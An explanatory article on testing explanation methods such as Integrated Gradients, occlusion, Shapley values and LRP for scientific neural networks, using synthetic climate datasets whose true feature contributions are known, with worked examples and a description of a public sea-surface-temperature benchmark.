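# Testing explanation methods for scientific neural networks on data with known causes

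## What do explanation methods compute, and why test them on a known answer?

An explanation method gives each input feature of a trained neural network a score, meant to show which features mattered for a prediction. When the input is a map, such as one of sea surface temperature, the scores also form a map, called a heatmap. Climate scientists and meteorologists use heatmaps to check whether a network predicts well for sensible reasons, to repair networks that predict badly, and occasionally to look for unnoticed physical connections. With real data, nobody knows what the correct heatmap looks like, so some researchers build datasets in which they decide beforehand how the output depends on the input. They train a network on this data, run the explanation methods, and compare the heatmaps with the known answer.

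### A skilful network and a plausible heatmap

Forecasts of El Niño, the irregular warming of the eastern tropical Pacific, show why this is worth the effort. In *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product*, Hui, Abbot and Webber (2026) trained three kinds of network on 10,000 years of output from the Zebiak–Cane model, a simplified simulator of the tropical Pacific and the air above it. Each network's ten-month forecasts explained more than 95% of the variance in an index of eastern Pacific temperature. They used a new method of their own to make a heatmap for the forecast of one extreme El Niño. The heatmap highlighted a deep layer of warm water along the equator. This fits the recharge oscillator, a well-established theory in which warm water builds up below the surface along the equator before an El Niño and drains away during it.

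Given that forecast and heatmap, the network may have learned the recharge mechanism. But the heatmap also contained a patch in the southeastern Pacific that the simplest form of the theory does not predict, and 54.5% of its summed squared scores fell on ocean currents that only weakly resembled the average currents before strong events. The heatmaps also changed with the explanation method and the type of network, though the three networks forecast about equally well. Hui and colleagues could test the highlighted pattern by pushing the simulator's state along it, and an El Niño generally followed, but nobody can run that test on the real Pacific.

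*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) objects to the habit of judging heatmaps by eye. A heatmap can look physically reasonable even when the network does something else, and some networks succeed in ways no expert would have thought reasonable. *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes, 2021) makes the point with an everyday example. If a network labels a photograph "cat" and the heatmap highlights the ears and nose, viewers are satisfied because of what they know about cats, but the network may have relied on something else in the photograph, such as the sofa.

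People cannot tell whether an explanation is correct just by looking at it, because the same heatmap can arise in more than one way. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) describe the possibilities in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations. A sensible-looking heatmap may mean that the network and the method are both sound, or that a faulty method has hidden a flawed network. A strange heatmap may mean that the method has accurately shown a flaw in the network, or that a faulty method has misrepresented a sound one. People who built the network are also prone to see what they hope to see.

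Having several explanation methods to choose from makes this worse. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, where the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. With that much disagreement, a scientist who tries several methods and keeps the most sensible-looking heatmap is mostly choosing the one that fits what they already believed.

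### Deletion tests and their limit

Researchers without a known answer often use deletion tests. In pixel-flipping, a common version, they remove features one after another, from highest score to lowest, replacing each with a placeholder value and tracking the prediction. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) gives the usual interpretation, that a smaller area under the resulting curve means the explanation better identified the features that mattered. This is a fair way to compare methods, because the ordering that makes the prediction collapse sooner probably has more important features at the top.

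The winning method is not necessarily right. Mamalakis and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that the steepest drop among the tested methods may be much gentler than the steepest drop possible. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, measured such a gap for a network that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They removed words in order of importance and scored each ordering by the average fall in the predicted probability. A random ordering scored 0.218, and the best of five standard methods scored 0.682. When they searched directly for high-scoring orderings, they reached 0.740. Ranking the five methods against each other could not have revealed that the best one fell short.

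Zhou and Shah were more optimistic. They suggested that if the score measures quality, the search itself could be used as the explanation method, and found that it also performed competitively against known answers. But this suggestion depends on the score, and there are reasons to distrust it. Deletion produces inputs unlike anything in the training data, so a prediction may fall because the missing region mattered or because the network was never trained on sea surfaces with holes in them. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) repeats this concern from earlier critics. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) found that filling the holes differently changed the ranking of explanation methods significantly, most of all for convolutional networks.

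One fix is to delete the highest-scoring pixels from every image, train a new network on what remains, and measure how much accuracy drops. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this procedure and acknowledged that the new network is not the one whose predictions needed explaining, and that accuracy can stay high because another feature carries the same information. The second problem is likely to be common in climate fields, where neighbouring grid points warm and cool together.

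Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) note in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* that studies of evaluation metrics keep finding many of them unreliable and unstable. They attribute this largely to the lack of an external reference. A known answer would provide one, but we can define that answer only after we say what the scores are supposed to measure.

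### Networks, sensitivity and attribution

A neural network computes its output through layers of simple units called neurons. Neuron $j$ multiplies each incoming value $x_i$ by a weight $w_{ij}$, adds up the products and a constant $b_j$ (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. The most common one in this literature is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs come close to those in the training examples.

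In a fully connected network, each neuron receives every value from the previous layer. A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters across a map, using the same weights at every position, so it can respond to a shape anywhere on the map. Pooling steps make the map coarser, and a few fully connected layers at the end produce the output. The CNN of Hui and colleagues takes four fields on a grid of 20 by 27 points and has 217,917 adjustable numbers. Although this is small by current standards, a scientist who read through all those numbers would learn almost nothing about why the network forecasts an El Niño.

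Researchers therefore use explanation methods that are *post hoc* (they work on a network after training) and *local* (they explain one prediction for one input). The scores from these methods mostly measure either sensitivity or attribution. Sensitivity is how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. Attribution is how much of the output, relative to a baseline, the method credits to an input. Mamalakis and colleagues use units to show the difference. If a network predicts rainfall in millimetres from ocean temperature in degrees, sensitivity is in millimetres per degree and attribution is in millimetres. When the baseline is average conditions, a patch of ocean at exactly its average temperature may have no attribution, because it doesn't differ from the baseline, but still have high sensitivity, because a slight warming would change the predicted rainfall a lot.

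An attribution heatmap also doesn't show how to change the prediction. Hui and colleagues give the example $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$ at the point $(1, -1)$, where the output is 2. Relative to $(0, 0)$, each input contributes $+1$, so the attributions are $(1, 1)$. But raising both inputs by the same amount leaves the output unchanged. The gradient, $(1, -1)$, shows that the output increases when $x_1$ rises or $x_2$ falls. Hui and colleagues count this against the usual notion of attribution and propose a different one, based on directions in the input space. The example can also be read as showing that a score of $+1$ is an input's share of credit for the output and doesn't indicate which way to change that input.

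Attribution always assigns credit for a difference, so it needs a baseline, the reference input against which that difference is measured. Sarpong and Commey list the common choices: an input of all zeros, the mean of the data, samples from the data, or a purpose-made input such as a blurred copy of an image. Climate researchers often feed their networks anomalies, meaning departures from the seasonal average, so an all-zero input represents average conditions. If the inputs were temperatures in kelvin, an all-zero baseline would represent an ocean at absolute zero, which is rarely a useful comparison.

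Many attribution methods aim for completeness, which means that the scores add up to the network's output at the input minus its output at the baseline. Completeness doesn't determine how to divide this total among the input features, and the methods' results differ mostly in that division.

### The methods and their formulas

Below, $\hat F$ is the trained network, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ the input, $x'$ the baseline, and $R_i$ the score of feature $i$.

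Gradient is the simplest method and the standard measure of sensitivity. It takes the slope of the output with respect to each input:

$$R_i = \frac{\partial \hat F}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

Slopes of deep networks can be very noisy from one grid point to the next. Smooth Gradient therefore adds random noise to the input $m$ times, with a fresh draw $e_1, \dots, e_m$ each time, and averages the slopes. If $G_i(x)$ is the Gradient score of feature $i$ at $x$, then

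$$R_i = \frac{G_i(x + e_1) + G_i(x + e_2) + \cdots + G_i(x + e_m)}{m}.$$

Sarpong and Commey show that this average estimates the exact gradient of a blurred version of the network. Some implementations average absolute values instead, so their scores are not the gradient of any function.

Input×Gradient turns a slope into an amount by multiplying it by the input:

$$R_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial \hat F}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

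The result has the units of the output, so it counts as attribution, with zero as the implied baseline. Using it amounts to assuming that the slope is the same all the way from zero to $x$. That is true for a linear function, but the slope of a curved function generally changes along the way, and the scores then don't add up to the right total.

Integrated Gradients deals with curvature by averaging the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

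$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial \hat F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha.$$

To derive completeness, let $g(\alpha) = \hat F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the output along the line. By the chain rule, $g'(\alpha)$ is the sum over all features of $(x_i - x'_i)$ times the slope of $\hat F$ with respect to feature $i$ at that point. Integrating from 0 to 1 shows that the sum of the scores equals $g(1) - g(0) = \hat F(x) - \hat F(x')$. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over tens or hundreds of steps; Hui and colleagues used 1,024.

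Occlusion needs no slopes. It sets one feature to zero, or to another baseline value, and records the change:

$$R_i = \hat F(x) - \hat F(x \text{ with } x_i = 0).$$

Occlusion is itself a deletion test on a single feature, and Zhou and Shah prove that it therefore scores best by construction on two of the deletion tests in use. A top score on those tests is no evidence in its favour. Occlusion can also miss redundant features. If a review contains three words of praise, removing any one of them may leave the model's output unchanged, and occlusion then gives all three a score of zero.

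Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, get round this by removing features in groups as well as singly. Let $N$ be the set of all $d$ features, $S$ a subset of them, and $v(S)$ the output when only the features in $S$ are present. Then

$$R_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The bracket is what feature $i$ adds when it joins the group $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ if the features are added in random order. So the Shapley value is the average amount that a feature adds, over all possible orders.

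Sarpong and Commey consider the exact sum generally infeasible beyond about 20 features because it runs over so many subsets, and the El Niño networks have 2,162 features. SHAP is a family of methods that approximate the sum. KernelSHAP fits a weighted linear regression to the network's outputs on masked inputs. Deep SHAP computes Shapley values for small components of the network and passes them backwards through it, and GradientSHAP averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines from the data.

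All of these methods need a definition of what it means for a feature to be absent. One option is to replace the feature with a reference value regardless of the other features. Another is to average over the values that are likely given the features still present. The two options agree only when the features are independent, which grid points on a climate map rarely are.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, works on the wiring of the network. It starts with the output, treats it as an amount of "relevance", and hands that amount back layer by layer until it reaches the input. Under the z rule, each neuron $j$ passes its relevance to the neurons below it in proportion to what they sent up:

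$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j, \qquad z_{ij} = w_{ij}x_i, \qquad z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j.$$

In networks with ReLU activations this gives the same scores as Input×Gradient, as Mamalakis and colleagues report. It also becomes unstable when $z_j$ is close to zero. The α1β0 rule avoids that by keeping only the positive contributions, $z_{ij}^{+}$, with $z_j^{+}$ as their total:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}^{+}}{z_j^{+}}\,R_j.$$

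The drawback is that the fraction can never be negative, so the scores keep the output's sign through every layer. A positive prediction therefore yields a heatmap with no negative scores, even where some inputs lowered the prediction.

### One example by hand

A rule with two inputs is enough to bring out the differences. Let

$$F(x_1, x_2) = C_1(x_1) - 2x_2,$$

where $C_1$ starts at zero, rises with slope 1 until $x_1 = 1$, and rises with slope 3 after that. One could think of a response to ocean warming that steepens past a threshold. $F$ is an additive function, a sum of terms that each depend on one input only. At the point $(2, 1)$ the first term is $1 + 3 = 4$ and the second is $-2$, so the output is 2. At $(0, 0)$ both terms are zero. Relative to that baseline, the true contributions are 4 and $-2$, and there is nothing to argue about. Suppose for now that a network has learned $F$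 perfectly.

The Gradient scores at $(2, 1)$ are the slopes, 3 and $-2$. Smooth Gradient gives the same scores if the noise is too small to carry $x_1$ below 1; otherwise, its score for the first input is less than 3. Input×Gradient multiplies each slope by its input, giving $2 \times 3 = 6$ and $1 \times (-2) = -2$. The score of 6 would be right for the first input if the slope were 3 all the way down to zero. Integrated Gradients averages the slopes along the path from $(0, 0)$ to $(2, 1)$. For the first input, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 3 on the second, so the average is 2, and multiplying by the input value of 2 gives 4.

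Occlusion sets one input to 0 and subtracts the new output from the original output, $F(2, 1) = 2$. Since $F(0, 1) = -2$ and $F(2, 0) = 4$, it assigns 4 to $x_1$ and $-2$ to $x_2$. Shapley values average an input's contribution over the orders in which the inputs can be added. Adding $x_1$ raises the output by 4 whether it is added first or second, so its Shapley value is also 4.

LRP needs a network, not just a formula for $F$. Three ReLU neurons reproduce $F$ for non-negative inputs: $\text{ReLU}(x_1)$ with output weight 1, $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$ with output weight 2, and $\text{ReLU}(x_2)$ with output weight $-2$. At $(2, 1)$ they contribute 2, 2 and $-2$ to the output, and the z rule assigns them these amounts as relevance. The first neuron passes its 2 to $x_1$. In the second neuron, $x_1$ contributes 2 to a sum that the bias reduces to 1, so $x_1$ receives twice the neuron's relevance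 of 2, or 4. The total for $x_1$ is therefore 6, the same overshoot as with Input×Gradient, and this calculation shows that the bias causes it. Under α1β0, the output's relevance of 2 goes entirely to the two neurons with positive contributions and from there to $x_1$, while $x_2$ gets nothing.

| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum (output is 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True contribution, zero baseline | 4 | −2 | 2 |
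| Gradient | 3 | −2 | different units |
| Input×Gradient | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| Occlusion | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| Shapley values | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| LRP, z rule | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| LRP, α1β0 rule | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The α1β0 scores in the last row add up to exactly the right total but don't show that $x_2$ lowered the output by 2, so a correct total doesn't guarantee correct individual scores. A differently wired network with the same outputs could also get different scores under this rule.

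Changing the baseline also changes the correct answer. Measured from $(1, 0)$, the first input contributes $C_1(2) - C_1(1) = 3$ and the second still contributes $-2$. For an additive function, a new baseline only shifts each term independently, and occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values still agree.

Explanation methods stop agreeing once inputs interact. Sarpong and Commey use $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$. With the baseline $(0, 0)$, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values assign one half to each input. With the baseline $(1, 0)$, Integrated Gradients assigns 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$, because only $x_2$ has changed. Occlusion with zeros assigns 1 to each input, since replacing either one with zero reduces the product to zero. All of these results are calculated correctly, but the product alone doesn't determine how to divide its value between the inputs. This is the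 main reason Mamalakis and colleagues chose an additive function for their sea-surface-temperature dataset.

### Where a mismatch can come from

The example assumed a perfect network. In a real test, a known rule $F$ produces the data, and a trained network $\hat F$ approximates that rule. The explanation method computes a heatmap from $\hat F$ alone, but the ground-truth explanation it is compared with usually comes from $F$. A poor match could therefore come from the network's error in approximating $F$, so it is not by itself evidence against the method.

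The network may have learned a different rule from the known one. Accurate predictions make this less likely but don't rule it out. Suppose the data contain another input, $x_3$, that always has the same value as $x_1$. A network that computes $C_1(x_3) - 2x_2$ makes perfect predictions on all such data. Integrated Gradients, applied to this network at the same point, correctly gives 4 to $x_3$ and 0 to $x_1$, but this looks like a serious error when compared with the known rule. Mamalakis and colleagues try to make this problem unlikely by training on far more samples than any observational record holds, so that $\hat F$ comes very close to $F$, but they still warn that the two are never identical.

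The network can also be correct while the explanation is wrong about what it computes. Input×Gradient's 6 and the zero that α1β0 gives to $x_2$ are both errors of this kind, which the tests are meant to find.

Even when the network and the method are both correct, the method can disagree with the reference because the reference measures a different quantity. Gradient's 3 is the correct slope at $(2, 1)$, but it differs from the 4 because the 4 is an attribution. Mamalakis and colleagues say that Gradient and Smooth Gradient are not directly comparable with their attribution reference, but include them because so many people use them. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) derives its references from the equations of a small chaotic system and accepts each one as a ground truth only for the family of methods it matches. Different baselines can also cause disagreement, so an attribution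 measured from average conditions will look wrong when compared with one measured from a cold year.

What a test can show also depends on who or what determined the correct explanation. The evaluation catalogue of the German research centre DFKI separates datasets whose generating process determines the right explanation from datasets where people have marked what they consider relevant. Datasets of the first kind can test whether an explanation is faithful to the network, provided that the network uses the intended features, while those marked by people test whether the explanation is plausible to people.

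Even expert labels may not show which parts of the input a network uses. Mamalakis and colleagues also trained a CNN to count atmospheric rivers, long narrow bands of water vapour, on simulated weather maps where meteorologists had outlined every river. They chose not to use the outlines as ground truth for the explanations because the network might use wind or moisture patterns elsewhere on the map.

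Miró-Nicolau and colleagues derive the reference from the network itself. They use synthetic data made of separable parts, such as a drawn bird with wings and a beak, remove one part cleanly, and take the change in the trained network's output as that part's true importance. The reference applies whether or not the network learned the intended rule, because it describes the network as it is. But the formula is the same as for occlusion, applied to parts instead of pixels. A method that divides the effects of interactions among parts in another defensible way, as Shapley values do, can therefore score worse without being wrong.

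## How is a dataset with a known explanation built?

If the inputs to a known rule never interact, each input's contribution to the output is unambiguous. Mamalakis and colleagues built their climate dataset on this idea. The task resembles seasonal forecasting in that a network predicts one number, such as rainfall in some region, from a global map of sea surface temperature. The maps are random but have realistic spatial patterns, and the number is a sum with one term for each patch of ocean. The researchers generated a million examples, trained a network on most of them, and compared the heatmaps from eight explanation methods with the terms of the sum.

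### Drawing the temperature maps

Each map has 458 ocean grid points, spaced 10° apart in latitude and longitude. The value at each point is an anomaly, so zero means the usual temperature for the time of year. Mamalakis and colleagues drew the maps from a multivariate normal distribution with mean zero. Its matrix $\Sigma$ contains the correlation between every pair of grid points, which they estimated from monthly observations.

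The procedure is easiest to see with two points whose correlation is $\rho$. Draw two independent standard normal numbers, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and set

$$x_1 = z_1, \qquad x_2 = \rho z_1 + \sqrt{1 - \rho^2}\, z_2.$$

With $\rho = 0.9$, the value at the second point is usually close to the value at the first, while with $\rho = 0$ the two are independent. The same construction extends to 458 points, so regions that warm together in the observations also tend to warm together in the synthetic maps, even when they are far apart.

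The synthetic maps differ from real ones in three ways. Because $\Sigma$ is a correlation matrix, every grid point has the same variance, whereas the real eastern equatorial Pacific varies much more than most of the ocean. The normal distribution is symmetric, so warm and cold events are equally strong on average. Each map is also independent of the others, so no event builds up over several months. These differences make the network's task less realistic, but they don't affect whether the ground-truth explanation is correct.

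Mamalakis and colleagues used one million monthly maps, or about 83,000 years of data, while 150 years of observations would supply only 1,800 maps. They chose this unrealistically large number so that the trained network $\hat F$ would come close enough to the known rule $F$ for the comparison to be fair.

### One function for each grid point

The rule had to be nonlinear, like most problems in geoscience, and its output had to be divisible among the inputs without argument. The simplest form that meets both requirements is an additive function:

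$$F(x) = C_1(x_1) + C_2(x_2) + \cdots + C_{458}(x_{458}).$$

Each local function $C_i$ depends only on the anomaly at its own grid point. If every $C_i$ were a straight line, the task would be ordinary linear regression and wouldn't require a neural network. Mamalakis and colleagues used piecewise-linear functions, which consist of straight segments joined at break points. Sines or squares would also work, but they didn't want to commit to one kind of curve, and piecewise-linear functions can approximate any curve with enough segments. ReLU, the activation function in their network, is also piecewise linear, with one break point.

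Every local function has five break points and therefore six slopes. One break point is always at zero. The other four are at randomly chosen quantiles of the values at that grid point, which keeps them within the range of the data.

For a made-up example, put the break points at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and let the slopes from left to right be 0.4, 0.2, 0.6, 1, 0.4 and −0.8. An anomaly of 1.5 crosses three segments on the warm side, each 0.5 wide, so its contribution is

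$$C(1.5) = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times (-0.8) = 0.3.$$

The same calculation on the cold side gives a contribution of −0.6 for an anomaly of −1.5. Warm and cold anomalies of equal size therefore have effects of different sizes. This asymmetry imitates the real climate, where El Niño and its cold counterpart, La Niña, do not have exactly opposite effects on rainfall outside the tropics.

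Mamalakis and colleagues drew the slopes at random too, as six maps, one for each segment, from the same distribution as the temperature maps. Neighbouring grid points therefore usually have similar local functions, as one would expect if nearby waters influence distant weather in similar ways. In the map for the warmest segment, the slopes are positive over most of the northern Pacific and the Indian Ocean and negative over the eastern tropical Pacific.

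To check realism, they averaged the temperature maps behind the highest 10% of outputs and found a pattern like La Niña, while the lowest 10% gave a pattern like El Niño. They count this as evidence that the dataset reflects the importance of these events for climate extremes. The evidence seems weak because they drew the slopes from observed correlations in which El Niño is the dominant pattern, so a random rule built this way would probably often respond to El Niño with higher or lower outputs.

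### Why each contribution is exact

Take any grid point $i$ and hold all the others at whatever values they have. Moving $x_i$ from zero to its actual value changes one term of the sum and leaves the rest alone, so the output changes by

$$C_i(x_i) - C_i(0) = C_i(x_i).$$

The change is the same whatever the other points are doing. Occlusion applied to $F$ therefore gives exactly $C_i(x_i)$. So do Shapley values, since every order of adding the inputs gives the same number. Integrated Gradients agrees as well. The slope of $F$ with respect to $x_i$ is just the slope of $C_i$, and adding up that slope along the path from zero gives

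$$x_i \int_0^1 C_i'(\alpha x_i)\, d\alpha = C_i(x_i) - C_i(0).$$

*Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) lists smooth additive functions among the cases where Integrated Gradients and Shapley values match. The local functions here have corners, but the integration path crosses only a few of them, so the integral is the same.

The condition $C_i(0) = 0$ means that an ocean at its average temperature produces the average response. It also makes the contributions unique. Without it, one could add 5 to $C_1$ and subtract 5 from $C_2$, changing both contributions without changing the rule.

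The condition also hides a possible weakness of some methods. Input×Gradient, for instance, always gives a score of zero to an input of zero. Mamalakis and colleagues discuss an example in their work on convolutional networks, which uses the same additive framework for images of circles and squares. They consider the rule $F(x) = \cos x_1 + \cdots + \cos x_d$ at the point where every input is zero. Each term equals 1, so they regard a heatmap of zeros as distorted. Relative to an all-zero baseline, though, zeros are the correct attribution, because the input is the same as the baseline. The disagreement is about whether the output at the baseline should be credited to the inputs. That output is zero in the temperature dataset, so the choice makes no difference there.

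### Training the network and scoring the heatmaps

Mamalakis and colleagues trained a fully connected network on 900,000 examples and kept another 100,000 for testing. The network has six hidden layers of 512, 256, 128, 64, 32 and 16 neurons, and about 410,000 parameters in total. The rule it has to learn contains 2,748 slopes.

On the test examples, the network explained slightly more than 99% of the variance in the output ($R^2$). Linear regression, which fits a straight line at every grid point, explained 65%. The gap confirms that the rule is substantially nonlinear.

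To score a heatmap, they computed its pattern correlation with the ground-truth explanation. Write $R_i$ for the method's score at grid point $i$, $T_i = C_i(x_i)$ for the true contribution, and $\bar R$ and $\bar T$ for their averages over the map. Then

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)(T_i - \bar T)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (T_i - \bar T)^2}}.$$

A value of 1 means the two maps match perfectly apart from scale and offset, and 0 means they have no linear relation. The table gives the results for two test maps and the average over all 100,000.

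| Method | Map with output 0.0660 | Map with output −0.1474 | Average over test maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −0.08 | 0.03 | near 0 |
| Smooth Gradient | −0.10 | 0.07 | near 0 |
| Input×Gradient | about 0.8 | 0.8 to 0.85 | about 0.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | about 0.8 | 0.8 to 0.85 | about 0.8 |
| Occlusion | about 0.82 | 0.8 to 0.85 | about 0.8 |
| LRP, z rule | about 0.82 | 0.8 to 0.85 | about 0.8 |

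For the map with the positive output, the true contributions were positive mainly in the eastern tropical and southern Pacific and the southeastern Indian Ocean, and negative over the Atlantic. The four successful methods reproduced this pattern. Gradient gave the wrong sign in the eastern tropical Pacific and the tropical Atlantic.

Gradient's near-zero scores are expected even if it measures slopes perfectly. If each local function were a straight line with slope $\beta_i$, Gradient would correctly return $\beta_i$, but the true contribution would be $\beta_i x_i$. Since $x_i$ is as likely to be negative as positive, the two would agree in sign about half the time, and their correlation would average about zero over many maps. Mamalakis and colleagues still consider Gradient suitable for estimating sensitivity.

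The four successes also aren't four independent results, because the z rule of LRP and Input×Gradient give the same scores in a ReLU network. To see why, suppose that neuron $j$ has relevance equal to its activation times $g_j$, the slope of the output with respect to that activation. If the neuron is active, its activation equals $z_j$, which cancels the $z_j$ in the denominator of the rule. Input $i$ then receives

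$$\sum_j w_{ij}x_i\, g_j = x_i \sum_j w_{ij}\, g_j = x_i\,\frac{\partial \hat F}{\partial x_i}.$$

Sarpong and Commey list a closely related equivalence for networks without biases. The version of the z rule used here includes the bias in $z_j$, so the cancellation also works for networks with biases.

### How the α1β0 rule loses signs

Mamalakis and colleagues had to score the α1β0 rule of LRP and Deep Taylor decomposition differently from the other methods. Deep Taylor redistributes each neuron's output relative to a nearby input where that output would be zero. In ReLU networks the two methods give similar heatmaps. For the map with output 0.0660, neither returned any negative scores. For the map with output −0.1474, α1β0 returned no positive scores, and Deep Taylor returned nothing because it is defined only for positive predictions.

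The α1β0 formula passes the sign of the prediction down to every input, which explains the missing signs. But the rule also highlighted the whole Atlantic for a positive prediction, instead of leaving it blank, even though the true contributions there were negative. This can happen because an input in a deep network reaches the output by many routes. If an anomaly raises the output by 1 through one hidden neuron and lowers it by 3 through another, its overall effect is −2, but α1β0 follows only the first route and gives the input positive credit. In a linear model each input has a single route, so one that lowers the output gets no credit. Mamalakis and colleagues found that the problem disappeared when they applied the rule to a linear model.

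They confirmed the mixing of signs over the whole test set by comparing the α1β0 heatmaps with two altered versions of the ground truth, one with negative contributions set to zero and one with absolute values. The heatmaps matched the absolute values better, so the rule was marking large contributions of either sign, not only the inputs that raised the output. Even then, it scored lower than the z rule. For the map with the positive output, α1β0 and Deep Taylor each scored about 0.58 against the absolute values.

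### What pattern correlation misses

If a heatmap has a correlation of 0.8 with the true contributions, it leaves 36% of their variation unexplained even after the best possible rescaling, because the square of 0.8 is 0.64.

The score is also unaffected by overall scale and any constant offset. Suppose the true contributions at three grid points are 4, −2 and 1, which add up to 3. A heatmap of 8, −4 and 2 has a correlation of 1 with them, although its values add up to 6. A heatmap of 7, 1 and 4 also has a correlation of 1, although it gives a positive value to the second point, which lowered the output. A method can therefore get the total wrong, or even some of the signs, without lowering its score. This matters if a scientist wants to read a heatmap as amounts, for example to say that the Indian Ocean added 10 millimetres of rain.

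Measuring the size of the errors would catch both problems. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025), a collection of small tests for explanation methods, uses mean squared error by default for most datasets where the correct scores are known. But a heatmap with exactly the right pattern and values three times too large has four times the mean squared error of a blank heatmap, even though it is clearly more useful to someone who wants to know where the important regions are. Reporting both measures would make sense, since they measure different things.

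The correlation is also harder to interpret because the temperature maps and the slopes both vary smoothly, so the contributions tend to form broad patches. A heatmap that gets a few of these patches right will score well, and the 458 grid points provide far fewer than 458 independent checks. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a method can locate a small but important region.

### Is the network or the method at fault?

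The missing 0.2 could come from the explanation methods or from the network. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) calls this uncertainty the blame problem and argues that it affects nearly every way of evaluating local explanations.

The linear regression shows how much a model's fit can affect the score. Mamalakis and colleagues also applied Input×Gradient to the regression and got an average pattern correlation of about 0.55, compared with about 0.8 for the network. Input×Gradient is exact for a linear model, so the gap between 0.55 and 1 comes entirely from the model's failure to learn the rule, though someone who saw only the score might have blamed the explanation method.

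An $R^2$ of 99% still leaves room for the same problem, because it corresponds to a typical error of about a tenth of the output's standard deviation. For the map with a true output of 0.0660, the network predicted 0.0802, which is about a fifth too high.

More importantly, errors in the contributions can cancel in the output. Suppose that two neighbouring grid points each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.95. The network gives the first point a slope that is too high by $\delta$ and the second a slope that is too low by $\delta$. The error in the output is $\delta x_1 - \delta x_2$, with variance

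$$2\delta^2(1 - 0.95) = 0.1\,\delta^2.$$

The errors in the two contributions have variance $\delta^2$ each, or $2\delta^2$ together, which is twenty times the variance of the error in the output. Training penalises only the output error, so it does little to correct the slopes. With stronger correlations, such exchanges between slopes add even less to the output error. Researchers later tested this by strengthening the correlations in this dataset.

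On a perfect copy of $F$, occlusion and Integrated Gradients with enough steps would both give exactly the true contributions and score 1. They can therefore fall short only if the network differs from $F$. The methods may still add to the shortfall, since such a network can contain interactions that $F$ lacks, and credit for these can be divided in more than one defensible way. But the network's imperfect fit is probably the main reason these two methods scored only about 0.8.

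Input×Gradient is harder to judge. In the made-up local function above, the slope at 1.5 is −0.8, so Input×Gradient would give −1.2 when the true contribution is 0.3. It would make such errors even on a perfect copy of $F$, yet it scored about as well as Integrated Gradients. This may be because the network learned smoother local responses than the real ones, which would make the slope at a point a better guide to the average slope, but we can't tell from the reported scores.

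A cleaner test would remove training. Lee and colleagues do this in *XAI-Units* by writing the weights of small networks by hand, so that each network follows the intended rule perfectly and any mismatch must come from the method or the reference. The same could be done for the temperature rule. A ReLU neuron can produce each bend in a local function, and six neurons are enough for one grid point, with two for the break point at zero and one for each of the other four. A single hidden layer of 2,748 neurons would therefore reproduce $F$ exactly. Running Input×Gradient on that network would show how much of its missing 0.2 comes from the method itself. The test would be less realistic, since scientists want to explain networks that have learned from data, and a trained network may spread its calculations over many layers in ways that a hand-built one doesn't.

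### What additivity leaves out

Each point's contribution depends only on its own temperature, so the rule can't represent a situation in which a warm Indian Ocean matters only when the eastern Pacific is also warm. The smooth maps of slopes make neighbouring points behave alike, but they don't make one point's contribution depend on another point's temperature.

Mamalakis and colleagues acknowledge that an additive rule may not represent more complex physical problems, and warn that the four best methods might do worse when features interact or when the network has a different architecture. Their dataset can expose a method that loses signs or confuses sensitivity with attribution. But interactions are what make sound methods disagree, so a dataset without them can't help a scientist choose between Integrated Gradients, occlusion and Shapley values for a system such as the atmosphere, where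 interactions are everywhere. Datasets based on physical equations can include interactions, but then someone has to decide the correct way to divide the output among the features.

Still, the simplicity makes a failure informative. If an explanation method gets the sign of the Atlantic's contribution wrong when the target is a plain sum and the network predicts it almost perfectly, there is little reason to trust the signs it gives on a real climate problem.

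### The public dataset

Anyone can download Colorado State University's *CSU Synthetic Attribution Benchmark Dataset* (2024) as a single file of 9.67 GB. Colorado State University documents four arrays in it, under a licence that allows reuse with attribution:

| Array | Contents | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| SSTrand | synthetic temperature maps | 18 × 36 × 1,000,000 |
| y | outputs of the known rule | 1,000,000 |
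| Cnt | true contribution of each grid point, relative to zero | 18 × 36 × 1,000,000 |
| W | slopes of the local functions | 18 × 36 × 6 |

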